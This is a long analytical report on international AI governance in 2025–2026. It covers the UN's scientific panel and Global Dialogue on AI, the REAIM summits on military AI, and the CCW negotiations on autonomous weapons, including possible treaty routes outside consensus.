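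The appointment would normally have passed without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the debate but gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

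Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee helped manage a leading Russian state bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one without withholding support from the other 39.

The United States delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She warned it not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States also complained about how the UN had selected the panel's members and feared that authoritarian governments would influence international bodies, Inquirer reported.

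Other states answered parts of this. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said these countries needed a fair say in how the world governs AI. Spain argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can manage alone. Britain accepted that the panel had to earn trust, and asked its members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

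The charge that the panel would regulate AI is weak, because the panel only summarises existing research in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order a company or a government to do anything. Washington could point out that evidence and agreed phrases often end up in later rules, as wording from Bletchley Park did in the Council of Europe's treaty, but a state would still have to choose to adopt those rules.

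The worry about influence is more substantial. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and Ukraine's complaint concerned a bank tied to the Russian state. Readers can learn about such ties through disclosure, but the ties remain. Excluding everyone with a connection to industry would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

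The American position had also hardened. In August 2025 the United States let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote. On the same day it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was clearly willing to stand alone but chose not to on AI. Six months later it did object, so a government's joining a consensus says little about whether it will support the result later.

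### What the panel has published

The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

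Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. This finding bears directly on international talks. The panel also found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. It warned that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems.

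Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report harder to dismiss, but it may leave out new dangers that researchers still disagree about. The panel itself noted that evidence on AI may become clear only when it is too late to act.

Governments help set the questions for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, review its drafts and approve its summary, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel must report every year and does not need government approval. It can keep up with the technology more closely, but it has less time for outside review, and ministers who had no part in a report may find it easier to ignore. Oweke says states also left the panel to write most of its own working rules because they could not agree on them, which is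 why Britain's request matters. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027.

### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the AI for Good conference. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the meeting. Tammsaar counts more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 states in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, with over 60 ministers. The figures may differ because some of those who registered did not attend.

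Ministers gave short national statements, and smaller sessions covered the social effects of AI, unequal access, safety and human rights. A minister and someone from outside government co-led each of these sessions. For example, Costa Rica's technology minister co-led the safety session with the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, according to the co-chairs' letter (United Nations (2026)).

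The Dialogue ended with a summary written by the co-chairs. Delegations did not have to negotiate or sign it, so no single delegation could weaken it, but governments are not bound by it either. The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that, in one of these areas, they described how gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop AI and benefit from it.

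Capacity-building united governments more than safety did. The co-chairs received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). In Geneva, Indonesia's minister summed up her government's position as "capacity before compliance". China's ambassador said that no country should be forced to take sides when choosing AI products, according to EIN Presswire's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*.

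*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, whereas the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. It suggests that the Dialogue could most easily produce commitments on wider access to AI. The statements offered little on where states should deal with threats to peace and security. The Global Network Initiative describes an event in Geneva where campaigners said it remained unclear how their contributions affected the results.

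### Is a seat for everyone worth the delay?

The panel's preliminary report appeared 21 months after leaders decided to create the panel. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president during the Geneva meeting, admitted that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She said groups of countries could act first, as they had on climate change (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

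A faster Assembly would still lack control over the technology. If every state except the United States and China voted for a limit on frontier models, the majority would hold about 10 per cent of the computing power that the panel counted. Those two countries could carry on as before, and Washington has said that it would. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, rejected a global framework for AI in June 2026 in favour of partnerships among free-market economies.

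Universal membership has advantages that smaller forums cannot offer. A ministry with no AI specialists can get its facts from the panel's report instead of relying on an American company or a Chinese embassy. Small states also help decide how the panel and the Dialogue are set up, whereas at a summit they need an invitation from the host. When a great power objects, as the United States did in February 2026, the other states can still go ahead.

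A government that brings an AI proposal to the Assembly should ask mainly for things the UN can do itself, such as commissioning a study, training officials or setting a date for a review. A request for states to restrain their own developers may win a large majority without changing anything, though the vote can still help measure support before treaty talks elsewhere.

### New York in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Tammsaar asked governments to come with specific commitments and the means to carry them out. The new co-chairs will have a harder task than he and López had, because under the 2025 resolution they must hold consultations among governments and agree on common understandings about priorities for AI governance.

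Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, and under what conditions, although the panel's current members serve until February 2029. If the United States refuses to join any common understanding, the co-chairs will have to either soften the wording enough to bring it back or send the text to the review without American support.

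## Agreeing principles for military AI outside the UN

The General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Military AI has had a separate forum since February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each state at a REAIM summit decides for itself whether to endorse the text, and no state can veto it. In 2026, both the United States and China declined to endorse the text.

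### Why the founders chose a wide subject

The first summit in the series resulted from a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). But the government chose a much wider subject for the summit, all of military AI.

States already had a forum for autonomous weapons in Geneva, but it was not designed for programs that help commanders predict where the enemy will attack, even though a wrong prediction can also start a battle. The wider subject of military AI probably suited defence ministries too, because a ministry that is buying AI has more reason to attend a meeting about using it responsibly than one about banning it. Kajsa Ollongren, the Dutch defence minister, said at the first summit that AI was crucial to the armed forces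 of the future, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023).

Harjani (2026) points out in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that REAIM also includes companies, which are often missing from talks between states. Asia Business Daily describes REAIM as a Track 1.5 forum because officials meet there with executives, academics and campaigners. Companies can explain what their systems do, but they also have a commercial interest, and they exhibited their products at the first two summits.

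### The Hague and the question of China's signature

About 2,000 delegates attended a summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The governments that endorsed its Call to Action agreed that people should remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with military AI, and promised to share good practices. Human rights experts objected that the text was not legally binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

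China endorsed the Hague text, though press accounts disagree about this. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including China and the United States. Reuters reported China's signature at the time, and Lee mentioned it again in 2024 in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. A Reuters report of February 2026, in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, gives the mistaken impression that China had endorsed neither of the first two REAIM texts. It probably confuses the two summits, since it calls both outcomes a "blueprint for action", the title of the Seoul text that China did refuse.

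### Seoul

South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. Ministers discussed how to turn general principles into action, and 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). These states agreed that responsible use means complying with international law, keeping people accountable, making systems reliable and easier to explain, and maintaining appropriate human involvement.

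China sent a delegation and took part in the ministers' discussion but did not endorse the text, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China had recommended in The Hague that states work through the UN.

| Summit | Host | States attending | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | About 80 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
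| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with four co-hosts | 96 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | 85 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

### The American declaration

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the summit in The Hague. It contains ten measures for armed forces. For example, endorsing states should review whether their AI systems comply with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and train the people who operate the systems. These states should also test each system for a defined use and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

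By November 2023, 45 countries had joined, including many American allies in Europe and Asia but not China, as Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Analysts told the newspaper that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options.

The Biden administration held one full meeting of the endorsing states, which set up working groups on accountability, oversight and assurance (evidence that a system works as intended). Harjani reports that all efforts to advance the declaration paused when the administration changed at the start of 2025. The endorsing states can still apply the measures to their own forces, but the United States no longer organises their meetings. A single election is less likely to disrupt REAIM because its host country changes.

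### From the summits to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea wanted to reach states that had not joined them at the summits, so in late 2024 they sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The First Committee backed it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the sponsors avoided competing with the Geneva weapons talks by asking the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views mainly on subjects other than autonomous weapons. He published the views in June 2025.

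The two governments proposed another resolution that autumn, to hold three days of informal discussions in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. This time the United States voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China neither opposed nor abstained on either resolution, which fits its stated preference for the UN.

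The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but a year later its delegation warned that the new one risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The new resolution did little more than arrange a meeting and a written summary, so the American objection makes sense only as a worry about later steps.

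According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the discussions took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first of their kind under the UN. Delegates covered topics from basic terms to possible next steps. Harjani observes that neither the secretary-general's report nor the June meeting had yet identified specific points of agreement among states. The UN has given the subject a much larger audience than the REAIM summits have, but the summits have produced more detailed texts.

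### What states endorsed at A Coruña

Spain wanted the third summit to turn agreed principles into practical measures. The meeting, planned for the second half of 2025, took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Reuters counted 20 principles in the outcome document, Pathways to Action, but the full text in REAIM (2026) has 21 numbered recommendations. The last is a request to future hosts to work more closely with industry.

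Many of the recommendations are specific enough for a defence ministry to assign to an official. Under these, armed forces should test each system for its intended uses, train operators before it enters service and keep records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. They should also have a way to report incidents and a senior official who coordinates work on responsible AI. Software that supports decisions should not replace human judgement. The text also warns that AI may advance faster than methods for checking it, and mentions artificial superintelligence as one possibility.

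The text suggests that states exchange information on national policies and legal reviews, visit one another's facilities and consider lines for crisis communication. These steps could reduce the risk of mistaken escalation, because an officer who knows how another country supervises its AI is more likely to recognise an accident. But they are all voluntary, and states should share information only "where consistent with national security", so a government could endorse the whole document and change very little.

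Some of the ideas came from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government announced at the first summit and that published its report in September 2025. Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, found that the A Coruña text generally reflected the commission's three guiding principles but only two of its five main recommendations. Governments accepted that military AI should rest on law and ethics, and that national policies should keep people responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the recommendations for a treaty on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

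Harjani and Liu think governments were wary of paying for new bodies, and that nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals. The Assembly's votes support the second point. In December 2025 it adopted a separate resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and France and Britain voted against. Both countries endorsed the A Coruña text two months later, but Spain might have lost their support if the text had included the commission's nuclear treaty.

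### Why endorsements fell

Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña endorsed the text on the closing day. Five more had joined by 26 February, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45 in total. Some governments seem to have needed more time, but the total is still well below Seoul's 61.

Of the 57 states on the official Dutch list from 2023, 24 are missing from Spain's 2026 list. Spain's list also includes twelve states that weren't on the Dutch one, among them Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. Some of the missing states may not have attended in 2026, so being absent from the list doesn't always mean that a state refused to join.

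Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. In the weeks before the summit, Europeans had worried that the United States might annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. This tension was probably not the main reason countries stayed away, since 24 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States endorsed the text, including Denmark. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia did not, though all seven had endorsed the 2023 text. The Baltic states and Poland depend heavily on American protection against Russia and had reason to avoid annoying Washington. But half of the 24 missing countries are smaller states in Asia, Africa and Latin America, such as Jordan, Malaysia and Rwanda, which have little reason to stay away because of a quarrel between Washington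 and Europe.

Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Assembly vote two months earlier fits her explanation, since far more governments supported a meeting than endorsed a list of practices. So does the New Delhi Declaration, a much vaguer text on civilian AI that both the United States and China signed two weeks after A Coruña. But the Seoul text was also more practical than its predecessor, and it gained endorsements overall despite losing China's. Specific wording can't explain the American position either, because the United States had already voted against the UN resolution, which called for almost nothing specific.

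The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side fears being the only one to hold back, and said that Russia and China were moving very fast. This fear matters most when restraint leaves a state with a weakness its rival could exploit. The A Coruña text does not limit any military capability, so a state that follows it alone mainly loses the time and money it spends on testing, training and paperwork, much of which also makes weapons more reliable. Ukraine endorsed the text while at war with Russia, and South Korea did so despite facing a nuclear-armed North Korea. The fear would be a stronger reason to refuse if governments expected the recommendations to become binding limits later.

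The United States and China probably had different reasons for not signing. The United States endorsed both earlier texts under Biden, then turned against international rules on military AI under Trump, who speaks of winning a race for dominance in AI. That change came before A Coruña and would have made an American signature unlikely whatever Spain wrote. China had already refused the Seoul text, when relations between Washington and Europe were much better. Its votes suggest that it is willing to discuss military AI at the UN but does not want to adopt detailed practices drafted by American allies.

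Harjani and Liu also think the delay before A Coruña made the series lose momentum. They reject the idea that the UN process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea lead both efforts. But even with the same countries leading both, a foreign ministry with few staff may decide to follow only one discussion of military AI, and choose the one at the UN because its country has a vote there.

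### Kenya's summit

The A Coruña meeting ended without a next host. On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that it would hold the fourth summit in Nairobi. The original dates were 7 and 8 April 2027, but Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) gives 14 and 15 April. Kenya has some preparation, having co-hosted the summit in Seoul and organised Africa's regional consultations in 2024 and 2025. It can also draw on UNIDIR (2026), which has advised successive hosts and can tell Kenya what governments objected to in earlier drafts.

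Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said the summit would focus on putting responsible AI into practice, including training and stronger institutions, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in April 2027, Africa’s first*. That focus could attract armed forces that are buying AI systems but have few people who can test them.

Harjani advises Kenya to focus on working groups that write guidelines on particular problems, a permanent way to involve companies, and regional consultations that also train officials, rather than make another general document its main goal. The working groups would revive a method from the stalled American declaration. If states could join each group separately, a government that refused the A Coruña text might still help write a common procedure for testing software that recommends targets.

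## Negotiating autonomous weapons rules when every state has a veto

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A government that dislikes a REAIM text, by contrast, can leave it unsigned while the others go ahead.

### How the convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate agreements attached to the treaty, called protocols, set the rules for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

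A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the documents of the November conference. The United States could therefore let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons without joining it. But a state may still want to block a protocol it would never join, because the protocol could restrict the state's allies and give critics a standard to judge the state by.

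The ICRC cites the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread. That precedent may be a poor guide to autonomous weapons, because few armies depended on such lasers, while many now want drones that can keep attacking after an enemy jams the link to the operator.

The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. In between, a group of governmental experts, open to all parties, does the detailed work. Most of the experts are diplomats and officials who speak for their governments. The group adopts its reports by consensus, and the parties then need consensus to give it a new mandate or adopt a protocol. An opponent of binding rules therefore has several chances to block them.

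States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. In 2023 they told the group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group would meet for ten days a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had just asked for a finished treaty by the same date. In Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), campaigners called the mandate the lowest common denominator.

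### The Dutch chair's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, worked from a *rolling text*, a single draft that the chair revises as states comment on it. He issued one version in November 2024 and revised all or part of it in March, May and September 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows.

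As time ran short, he narrowed the discussion. For the March 2026 session, he planned to skip the general debate, take comments on each part of the draft, and then ask delegations to focus on their differences. He also urged them not to bring new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Some participants in his January consultations had already noticed that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

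The last session opened on 31 August. In den Bosch told delegates that they had to produce the set of elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a UN transcript. He had sent them a revised draft of the report that morning. They adopted it by consensus on 4 September, the final day.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon, combined with technical components, that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. A missile fired at a particular radar station at a moment the officer chooses is therefore outside the description, even if software steers it. If the officer instead releases a drone to look for any radar station over the next six hours, the drone is probably covered.

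The elements include practical measures to help armed forces comply with the laws of war:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible human chain of command.
- Set suitable limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation.
- Make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon.
- Guard against bias in data and models, and against operators trusting a machine's judgement too readily.

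States also agreed that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

The states did not agree on what to ban. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said the group had only restated general principles of the law, and that a ban on systems with unpredictable effects had broad support but was left out of the final text. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reports that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the September text.

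The general law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But each armed force judges for itself whether it can meet these requirements with a new weapon. A specific ban on unpredictable systems would give other states a clearer basis for challenging that judgement. The ICRC (2026) also wanted a ban on systems designed or used to target people directly, which would apply regardless of how well a machine can distinguish combatants from civilians.

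### Four plans for the Review Conference

The experts' report went to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The parties had first offered the presidency to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, according to a UN transcript. Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni eventually took the post. Governments arrived with different ideas about what the experts should do next.

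| Plan | Text to produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

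The figures come from 日本時事新聞. The conference paper seems to match a two-year plan for a binding protocol that a Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed to Thöni. If so, the president began with a proposal close to the majority's position, which left him room to retreat.

In its working paper, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision is reasonable, since amending a treaty can take years, but the one about speed is weaker because the American plan would not have produced a first version until two years after the date by which the seven states wanted a draft protocol.

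Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany had proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules. Both accounts could be true if the two governments preferred a treaty but thought an open mandate was the most they could get. The conference settled on something close to the plan Coyle described.

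### How the week went

Russia stopped the conference before it reached any of these plans. It refused to approve the agenda unless observers, including the European Union, spoke only at the end of the session. A Russian delegate accused the EU of "politically motivated statements". No other state supported the demand, according to a report by the German news agency DPA relayed by IBTimes UK, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block the agenda alone.

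The states continued in informal meetings, AFP reported in Boursorama's *Accord à la conférence de l'ONU vers un possible encadrement international*, so the dispute about observers did not end the talks on weapons. One diplomat told AFP that positions moved closer during the week. A chair who expects trouble over procedure would benefit from preparing an informal format, with rooms, interpreters and a draft, before the first formal session.

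Delegates did their last bargaining in the corridors. Late on Friday a group of them surrounded their Russian colleague during a break meant to be short, and later 15 representatives talked quietly in a stairwell. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that some countries had the power and others the majority. Thöni announced the result after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also dropped part of their final declaration and could not formally review how states were applying the existing protocols. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted these failures at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties. Russia had kept the conference from completing much of its other work without gaining anything lasting on observers.

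### What the compromise bought

Thöni told AFP that some governments would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument but agreed to "elaborate" one. That instrument could be anything from guidelines to a treaty. Washington could therefore agree without accepting that a treaty was coming, and supporters of a treaty could say that the experts would at last write an instrument instead of listing its elements.

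The supporters also got an earlier deadline. The experts must report to the parties in 2028, three years sooner than the United States proposed. In 2027 the experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the parties will hear about their progress when they meet from 10 to 12 November. The convention's small support office will gain one full-time employee.

The compromise postponed the argument over legal force. The experts are supposed to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, but they must agree by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block the recommendation. Even if they recommend a protocol, the parties will need another consensus to adopt one. Under the mandate, the experts also consider whether the laws of war need further development, which lets the United States repeat its argument that existing law is enough.

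Thöni said the coming talks should clarify which weapons states could ban and which they could regulate. The experts failed to settle largely the same question in September, and they will have the same ten days a year. Leaving the legal form open may help a little, since a government can discuss a strict rule more freely before it knows whether the rule will bind it. But it may make governments more cautious, because any sentence they accept as guidance could end up in a treaty.

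Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, called the mandate watered down, while a diplomat from a country that supports new laws said it was disappointing but "could have been much worse", as The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported.

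These verdicts differ partly because some speakers judge progress against the 2023 mandate and others against the pace of weapons development. The experts have moved from elements to an instrument since that mandate, but two more years is a long time at the pace weapons are developing. Stop Killer Robots says armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons in Ukraine, while experts cited by DPA see no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a human operator did in a particular attack. If the campaigners are right, by 2028 more armies will have weapons they do not want to give up.

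### The campaign outside Geneva

Supporters of a treaty had spent years gathering votes outside the CCW. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments in Belén, near San José, where more than 30 states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone later hosted meetings for their own regions. Regional meetings are useful because more than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW, and many that do have ministries too small to send a weapons lawyer to Geneva twice a year. Neighbours can also agree on a common position that one small state can present for all of them.

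Austria took the subject to the General Assembly. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to adopt Austria's first resolution, which asked Guterres to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna that drew delegates from more than 140 states. A second resolution later that year led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where states outside the convention could take part on equal terms.

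All this made opposition more visible, although states kept their veto in Geneva. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported Austria's first resolution in 2023, under Biden.

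Governments and campaigners quote several other counts of support, which measure different things. The Express Tribune reported that around 100 countries backed binding rules at the November conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 that had ever expressed support for a binding instrument, including states outside the convention. Only a little over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. The 163 votes in New York are the highest count, but a state could vote for negotiations on an instrument and still want it to be non-binding. A government planning a treaty conference should therefore expect closer to 100 supporters than 163.

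### Staying with consensus

The best reason to stay in the CCW is that the states with the most advanced weapons take part in it. Japan, which faces North Korea, China and Russia, told the UN in 2024 that rules would work only if countries with advanced technology helped make them. It preferred effective rules to legally binding ones. If the United States and Russia accepted even a modest requirement to limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets, that might protect more civilians than a strict ban among countries that do not make such weapons.

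However, states can spend years in a consensus forum without getting that requirement. The ICRC had already complained of missed opportunities after the previous review conference, in 2021. Delay sets back only the governments that want new law, because the others are content with existing law. The majority can change that only if blocking the talks would lead to something the objector likes even less.

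A simple inequality shows why. Let C be the cost to a military power of a treaty that others write without it, such as criticism and allies who refuse to host its weapons. Let q be the chance that blocking the Geneva talks leads to that treaty, and c the cost of accepting the text in Geneva. If acceptance would end the campaign for an outside treaty, the state does better to accept when

c < qC.

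With C = 10 and q = 0.1, the state will accept a text only if its loss from that text is less than 1. If supporters find a host and money for an outside conference and raise q to 0.5, the state will accept a loss of up to 5. These numbers are invented, and C may be close to zero for a government that ignores criticism and has few allies. But the model is a reason to think that preparing another route can help the Geneva talks as well as replace them.

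The convention contains a partial way around the veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 of the 128 parties and says that 66 have declared they are ready to negotiate from the experts' text. That is a margin of one, assuming that every government that made the declaration would also support calling a conference over US and Russian objections. Even then, the majority can only call the conference. The states that attend would still have to agree on how to adopt a protocol, and opponents would probably insist on consensus again.

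### Voting in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can call a treaty conference by majority vote or adopt a treaty text itself, which states then choose whether to join. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Within days, supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a major power that stays out at first may still join later.

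Supporters of the arms trade treaty already had a finished text, which the major exporters had helped to write. There is no such text on autonomous weapons yet. The Assembly would therefore be most useful in 2028, if the experts in Geneva finish a good draft and one or two governments block it. Calling a conference earlier would let every UN member help draft the rules, but the United States and Russia could stay away and then dismiss the result as the work of states with little military experience.

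Governments can also easily vote for something they do not intend to carry out. Joining a treaty could mean giving up weapons, so some of the 163 would probably hesitate, especially those that depend on American protection.

### A treaty among the willing

Canada led the effort behind the first major weapons treaty to emerge from a failure in the CCW. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada hosted sympathetic governments in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the other states refused American requests for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. That December, 122 states signed the treaty, but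 the United States, Russia and China did not.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree to start negotiations. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of the following year, and 94 states signed it there in December 2008. The three largest military powers again stayed out. The CCW's parties kept trying to write their own rules on cluster munitions until 2011, when the talks collapsed, partly because supporters of the Oslo treaty would not endorse a weaker text.

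Both groups had a clear aim, and only states that accepted it helped write the treaty. The host set an early date for signing, and campaigners brought survivors and doctors to press ministers. The effects extended beyond the member states. States destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

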